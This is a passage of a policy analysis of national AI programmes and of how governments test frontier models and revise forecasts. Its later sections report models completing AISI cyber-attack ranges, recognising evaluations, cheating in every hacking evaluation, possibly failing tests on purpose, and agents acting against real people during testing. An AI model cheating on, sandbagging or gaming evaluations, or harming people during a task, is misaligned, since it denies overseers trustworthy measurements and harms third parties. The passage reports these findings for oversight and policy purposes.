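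In February 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, promised an early version of its platform that year (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). His department showed it in a Washington hotel on 22 July, 30 days before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience waited through "several delays and false starts" and that some were disappointed to be shown a pre-recorded video. In the video, users could pick a model, generate a key and start work without waiting for a purchase order. Gina Tourassi, an associate laboratory director at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that letting people from many institutions log in with one identity had been both a technical and an administrative problem.

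That may well be useful to scientists who usually wait months for software. But FedScoop describes access to models and tools, whereas Trump had asked for a capability that worked for at least one of the national challenges. A recording also doesn't show how often the software fails, and the Denver vehicle of the 1980s had to drive in front of its audience.

In July the Department of Energy also announced 278 awards to research teams, worth $250 million, and promised the rest by mid-September. It announced them on 8 October, about three weeks late. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The number of awards shows how quickly the department can give out money, but the teams' findings will take years to emerge.

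In June NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle that had already flown. The agency credited AI, powerful computers and 3D printing with getting it from design to flight faster and more cheaply. A flight is better evidence than a video, but in its summary the agency gave no figure for the time or money saved. It also did not separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which can speed up a prototype by itself.

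### Doubling research productivity

The mission's best-known target, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from the Energy Department's launch statement, NETL's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*. Trump's order does not include it. Gil later applied the goal to all American research and development, which costs about $1 trillion a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

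If productivity rose at a steady rate, doubling it in ten years would take annual growth of

$$2^{1/10} - 1 \approx 7.2\%$$

American research should therefore have been about 7% more productive in November 2026 than a year earlier. Checking this would first require a definition of productivity. GAO found no accepted measure in 1997, and the phrase "productivity and impact" does not provide one.

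Counting papers would be the easiest method but probably the worst. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million a year and publishes 100 papers. If its scientists use AI to write faster and split each result into two papers, they will publish 200 for the same money without discovering anything more. A breakthrough in fusion could also count as only one paper.

Even with a good measure, it would be hard to know whether Genesis had caused the improvement. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies another $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Together, these commitments are less than 1% of what the country spends on research in one year. Scientists are adopting AI regardless of the programme, so the department could reach its goal mainly because of models it neither built nor paid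 for.

Some of the individual challenges have better targets. In one, the department aims to complete nuclear energy projects in half the time and cut reactors' operating costs by more than 50%. Engineers can check both against earlier projects if the department says which ones. The Institute for Progress recommended choosing a few such goals and asking Congress to fund them.

The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department, which would have supported Genesis, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed capping funding for Genesis work in three existing offices at about $468 million. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale without Congress.

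It is also hard to say how much of the money is new. The Institute for Progress says most of it has come from the department's regular budget. The American Institute of Physics found that early awards seemed to mix new projects with ones already planned, since the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026) reports that Gil disputes accounts of his office diverting money from other research. If a laboratory gets $10 million for Genesis and loses $10 million from its existing grants, the programme's total rises but the laboratory can do no more research than before.

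Trump's order requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year on topics including "measurable scientific advances". It does not require him to publish the report or send it to Congress, and it does not assign an outside body to check it. The Department of Energy has kept the same target but now describes the mission in more ambitious terms. Its website refers to harnessing "Super Intelligence", where the order referred to AI.

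### China's AI Plus policy

In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guideline for using AI throughout science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the dated targets. The "penetration rate" of intelligent terminals (devices with AI built in, such as phones and computers) and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy" by 2035.

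The State Council has not explained what its percentage targets are percentages of. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the Chinese term as "penetration rate", while Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, renders it as "usage rate". English readers could take these for different measures. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how to measure AI penetration.

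Suppose 80 out of 100 people own a phone with an AI assistant, and 10 use the assistant at work. Penetration is 80% if officials count phone owners but 10% if they count people who use the assistant at work, and only the first figure would meet the 2027 target.

Officials could also reach that figure without persuading anyone to do anything. Suppose people replace their phones every three years, and every phone sold after August 2025 comes with an assistant. By the end of 2027, 28 months later, the share of people who own one would be

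$$\frac{28}{36} \approx 78\%$$

The target would be harder to meet for agents than for terminals, because people have to give agents work to do. Combining the two in one percentage could let normal phone sales hide slow progress with agents.

A vague target may still change behaviour. The United States Studies Centre argues that China can hold to a long-term policy because it has no elections to interrupt it, and that the short deadline adds urgency. An earlier industrial plan had mixed results in aviation and computer chips but still greatly expanded Chinese manufacturing. Local officials who want to please Beijing may promote AI even if no one has defined the percentage. They also have a reason to choose whichever way of counting gives the highest rate. Until the State Council chooses a definition and someone to apply it, outsiders will learn very little from a reported rate of 60% or 75%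 about how much people use AI.

### Britain's action plan

In January 2025 the British government committed to the 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. A year later it reported that it had met 38 of them. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, ministers launched a public dashboard alongside a written report. Britain was more open than the Pentagon, which was secretive about Replicator, because readers can examine the list and dispute it. But the prime minister's data science team built the dashboard, whereas Britain had appointed evaluators from two universities for the Alvey programme in the 1980s.

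The score of 38 out of 50 weights every recommendation equally, so publishing a plan counts as much as building a supercomputer. It also hides differences between subjects. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and was still working with regulators on "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision.

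The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) also reports that investors and others had pledged £68 billion since January 2025 and that the government had designated five "AI Growth Zones". Pledges can fall through, though, and a designated zone may not have a working data centre for years.

Computing power has a firmer target. Britain had 21 exaFLOPs of AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 2 the year before, and wants 420 by 2030. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. The tenfold increase makes the remaining twentyfold increase look manageable, but it started from a very small base. Britain added 19 exaFLOPs in that year. To reach 420 it has to add

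$$\frac{420 - 21}{5} \approx 80$$

exaFLOPs a year, more than four times as many. Even then the machines would be useful only if researchers had the software and staff to run them, which GAO's auditors found lacking in DARPA's parallel computers in 1993.

Lewis Silkin reports that a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service are now "AI-enabled". This is a large change for a big public service, but the figure measures use, not whether hospitals find cancers sooner. If the software flags 100 X-rays and radiologists had already noticed the problem in all of them, the share of AI-enabled X-rays rises even though the flags helped no patient. The software might still save time by putting urgent cases first. The health service could find out whether patients benefit by comparing waiting times and missed cancers at similar hospitals with and without the software.

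### Money, units, use and capability

Managers have more control over some of these targets than others. An energy secretary can decide how much money to award this year but not whether a fusion experiment works. It is therefore fairer to judge managers by spending and deliveries, but targets for use and capability give the public more useful information. Adding a second measurement can make each kind of target harder to meet without producing a real benefit.

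| Kind of target | Example | How it can mislead | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £68 billion pledged in Britain | Pledges lapse, or old budgets get a new label | Money spent, minus what was already planned |
| Units delivered | Thousands of Replicator drones | Officials count orders, or deliver drones that troops cannot use | Working drones in trained units |
| Use | 70% penetration in China by 2027 | People own AI products but ignore them | What users achieve with and without AI |
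| Capability | Nuclear energy projects in half the time | Managers choose an easy project or a slow one for comparison | Results on projects that outsiders choose |

Capability targets most resemble the targets of 1983, and they have the same weakness if their conditions are too easy. Governments now rarely make them headline promises. Neither Replicator's main target nor China's percentages specify what a system has to do by itself, and Britain's target of 420 exaFLOPs measures computing power rather than what AI can do. Governments have thereby avoided DARPA's mistake of promising machine vision by a certain year, but they could meet most of their targets with AI that does very little for anyone.

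### China as the new rival

American officials now use China much as Cooper used Japan in 1983. Trump opened the Genesis order by declaring that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The order does not name a rival, but *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's aim as restoring American leadership against China. FedScoop describes outcompeting foreign adversaries as one of the mission's ultimate goals. Replicator was also a response to China, according to Responsible Statecraft. By contrast, Britain's technology minister, Liz Kendall, said of data centres that the country "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China".

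Some evidence supports the American argument. The Institute for Progress reports that China recently moved ahead in conventional supercomputing, a field the Energy Department had long led. China's targets also show that its government wants AI in nearly every part of the economy soon, even if nobody knows how it will measure this.

But the supercomputer that gave China its lead uses ordinary microprocessors, which suit scientific simulations. American companies have spent more than $100 billion on data centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. The Chinese machine is therefore a better reason to buy conventional supercomputers than to build an AI platform. The two governments also have different goals, so both could claim to have won if 90% of Chinese people use AI devices in 2030 and American scientists become twice as productive by 2035.

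Even if the race is real, a particular programme may not help to win it. Drones may be worth buying because of China, but the Pentagon would still need to know whether it had hundreds or thousands of them. Appeals to rivalry seem to have raised less money this time, at least for Genesis. In 1983 a congressional aide urged DARPA to ask for more than it wanted, but in 2026 both chambers refused the $1.2 billion request.

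### Private firms at the frontier

In 1983 American AI research depended mainly on DARPA's money. Private companies now lead in developing AI and applying it to science, and often have more computers, staff and money than federal laboratories, according to the Institute for Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic, the chip maker NVIDIA and others have signed agreements with the Energy Department. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November 2026, up from about 40 in July.

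Some government targets are more realistic than DARPA's because they set dates for using existing models, which is closer to scheduling engineering work than to forecasting a discovery. Gil can offer scientists a choice of models because companies have already built them, while DARPA promised applications that relied on vision and language software nobody had yet written.

It also makes the government's contribution harder to value. The companies' $2.5 billion consists of computing time, access to models and "tokens", the small pieces of text that AI companies use to price their services. If a company charges $10 for tokens that cost it $2 to supply, a $100 million contribution costs it $20 million. Scientists may still get $100 million worth of use from it, but only if they would otherwise have bought that much.

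For the same reason, the Institute for Progress warns the Energy Department against building what companies are already developing, such as general AI tools for science. It recommends work that companies have less reason or ability to do, including basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the electricity grid. A target in one of those areas would test the programme better, because the department could not meet it just by waiting for the next commercial model.

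## How governments track AI progress and correct their forecasts, 2023–2026

In 1983 DARPA could ask its own contractors what AI could do. The companies that build today's leading models don't depend on public money, so governments have to rely on what those companies disclose or test the models themselves. Britain and the United States have set up bodies to do this testing. Unlike the 1983 forecasts, which were too optimistic, recent ones have mostly been too low.

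### Who tests the models

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 leading systems. It measures how well these systems can break into computer networks, help with chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, and work without supervision. It also tries to defeat the safeguards that companies put on their models.

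Companies voluntarily give AISI access to their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by early 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. It doesn't need a company's agreement to test a model that anyone can download.

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two sometimes work together, and in July 2026 they tested China's Kimi K3 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the one before him held the job for only days.

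Ministers learn of AISI's results through other parts of government as well as through published reports. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps design AISI's hacking tests and advises organisations on the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cited AISI's findings in June 2026 when it described trials of AI for defending government networks. DSIT and NCSC also warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in artificial environments provide limited evidence about real ones.

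Members of Congress have less information. CAISI stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

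The White House also finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing advanced models, including their hacking abilities. It did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies may know what the government expects, but outsiders can't check whether a model met those expectations.

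### Eight months of hacking tests

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It gives them 95 separate puzzles at four levels of difficulty, and it builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. A model can be good at the puzzles and still fail on a range if it loses track of what it has already tried.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The table combines later results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

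| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
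| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, given so few attempts. If both versions of Mythos had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones, the newer one would beat the older by three or more successes about 13% of the time. The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to chance, because a model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time.

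Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with an American security firm and did not deliberately plant a way in. The models started on an attacker's computer, connected to the network but without a password, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator with no other information from AISI. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) presumably give the time of the fastest run.

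AISI listed several reasons for caution. The models ran without their safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and the engineers had switched off one of Windows' main protections. A misconfigured router let the models appear to be inside the network and skip the outer machines. This mistake made the range easier than AISI intended, but it can't explain why the newer models did so much better if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage.

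The security company Irregular had reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right because the two testers used different targets, but an official who had read only Irregular's report would still have been surprised in December.

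AISI was also surprised, having expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", Shanklin reports. By 2 December the NCSC was telling organisations to reassess their ability to withstand attacks. The test led quickly to official advice, which didn't depend on anyone having predicted the result.

### Forecasts that were too low

AISI had already corrected its forecasts twice. It tracks a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first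 AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that this could be a new trend or a single jump.

Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted an advance within six months, a reader who assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

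Todd's forecast for FrontierMath proved too low within months. The benchmark consists of very hard mathematics problems and gives credit only for correct answers, which a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts for open problems were even less accurate. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

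Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but fairly close on most of the others. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, so a finance ministry that made the same assumption would have been right so far.

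AI company leaders had reasons to exaggerate, but over these 18 months their forecasts were closer than those of superforecasters with no stake in the industry. In 1983, by contrast, DARPA's specialists expected research money and predicted too much. That case is a reason to distrust forecasts from people who stand to gain from them, but a government that discounted the companies' claims on those grounds could have ended up with a worse forecast. Eighteen months of fast progress is a short record, though, and the same optimism would be much less accurate if progress slowed.

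### What a ten-year milestone is worth

AISI's two estimates allow a rough answer. If a capability doubles every $d$ months, it grows over ten years by a factor of

$$2^{120/d}$$

If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 49 million. A model that can now do a one-hour task would in the first case be able to do one that takes a person 16 years of full-time work, and in the second, 24,000 years. AISI revised its estimate from eight months to 4.7 within three months, which raises the ten-year forecast by a factor of about 1,500. The same correction only about doubles the one-year forecast, from 2.8 times the current task length to 5.9 times.

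Neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for a decade, and few real jobs take thousands of years, so a minister who used either trend to set a milestone for 2036 would be mostly guessing. A ten-year date still makes sense for things that take ten years to build, such as power stations, or to state a programme's purpose. But it is much less useful for judging whether the technology is on course than a one-year forecast that somebody checks.

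### Why the measurements can mislead

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. An official who saw only the first score would have thought the problem was solved. Keeping test data hidden helps, as it did with DARPA's speech tests. NIST, which scored those tests and is CAISI's parent agency, opened a platform in July 2026 that grades AI on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

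Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its estimate of 4.7 months, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. AISI's limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through, and AISI would probably have recorded a failure.

Models can also work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to conceal its location from it. The agent named the institute, inferred its operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Other models cheat, and AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating raises a model's score and deliberate failure lowers it, so testers can't correct for both by adjusting scores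 in one direction.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during an evaluation. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For several weeks the government lacked its most important measurements in a field where its forecasts had been going out of date within months.

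Information about progress inside the companies is the hardest to get. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI, sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to interview about fifteen employees and examine internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

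METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers have little chance of settling the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But removing the evidence leaves legislators with a conclusion they can't check.

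A company's public wording can also differ from its private view. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but the public one sounded more certain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of access and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators read the evidence without publishing it.

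### Four ways to revise a forecast

The simplest method is a scheduled review. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and the UK government (2025) presented it as a picture of how quickly AI was improving in controlled tests. Regular reviews can change decisions while they still matter, unlike a review at the end of a programme. But a government that used AISI's November 2025 doubling time until the following November would have spent nine months using a figure that AISI had already cut by about 40%. More frequent reviews cost more, and they need protection because a government can easily stop publishing them, as CAISSI's silence shows.

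Conditional funding puts more pressure on the people doing the work, because a programme loses its money if it misses a target. DARPA used this method for the CALO assistant, which had to pass a test each year. It suits government-funded projects but gives governments little influence over companies that raise their own money. Fast progress also makes it hard to choose a target. At the start of 2026, a ministry might have agreed to renew a laboratory's grant if its system reached 60% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. That target would have looked demanding when the best score was 40%, but by September the laboratory could have met it by renting a commercial model.

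A threshold ties an action to a result instead of a date. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify regulators of any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold is fairly easy to check, but it measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Companies have written thresholds for capability. OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level in hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI treated this level as relevant because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

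It is difficult to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Irregular and AISI got different results for GPT-6 Astra, which shows how much can depend on what counts as "hardened". A company that judges its own models also has an interest in the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

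Governments can also pay outsiders for forecasts. In 2024, AISI funded Epoch AI to ask researchers why they disagreed about how soon AI would automate AI research. Such forecasts can give the odds that DARPA's 1983 plan left out, and they can come from people who don't run the programme. A team of superforecasters used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, so a ministry could ask for a new forecast every week.

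However, the superforecasters' independence did not make them right about AI. Ministries also usually need conditional forecasts, such as how much cheaper nuclear power will be if they fund one programme instead of another. Alexander lists these among the unsolved problems. They are hard to score because a ministry will fund only one programme, so nobody will see what the other would have done.
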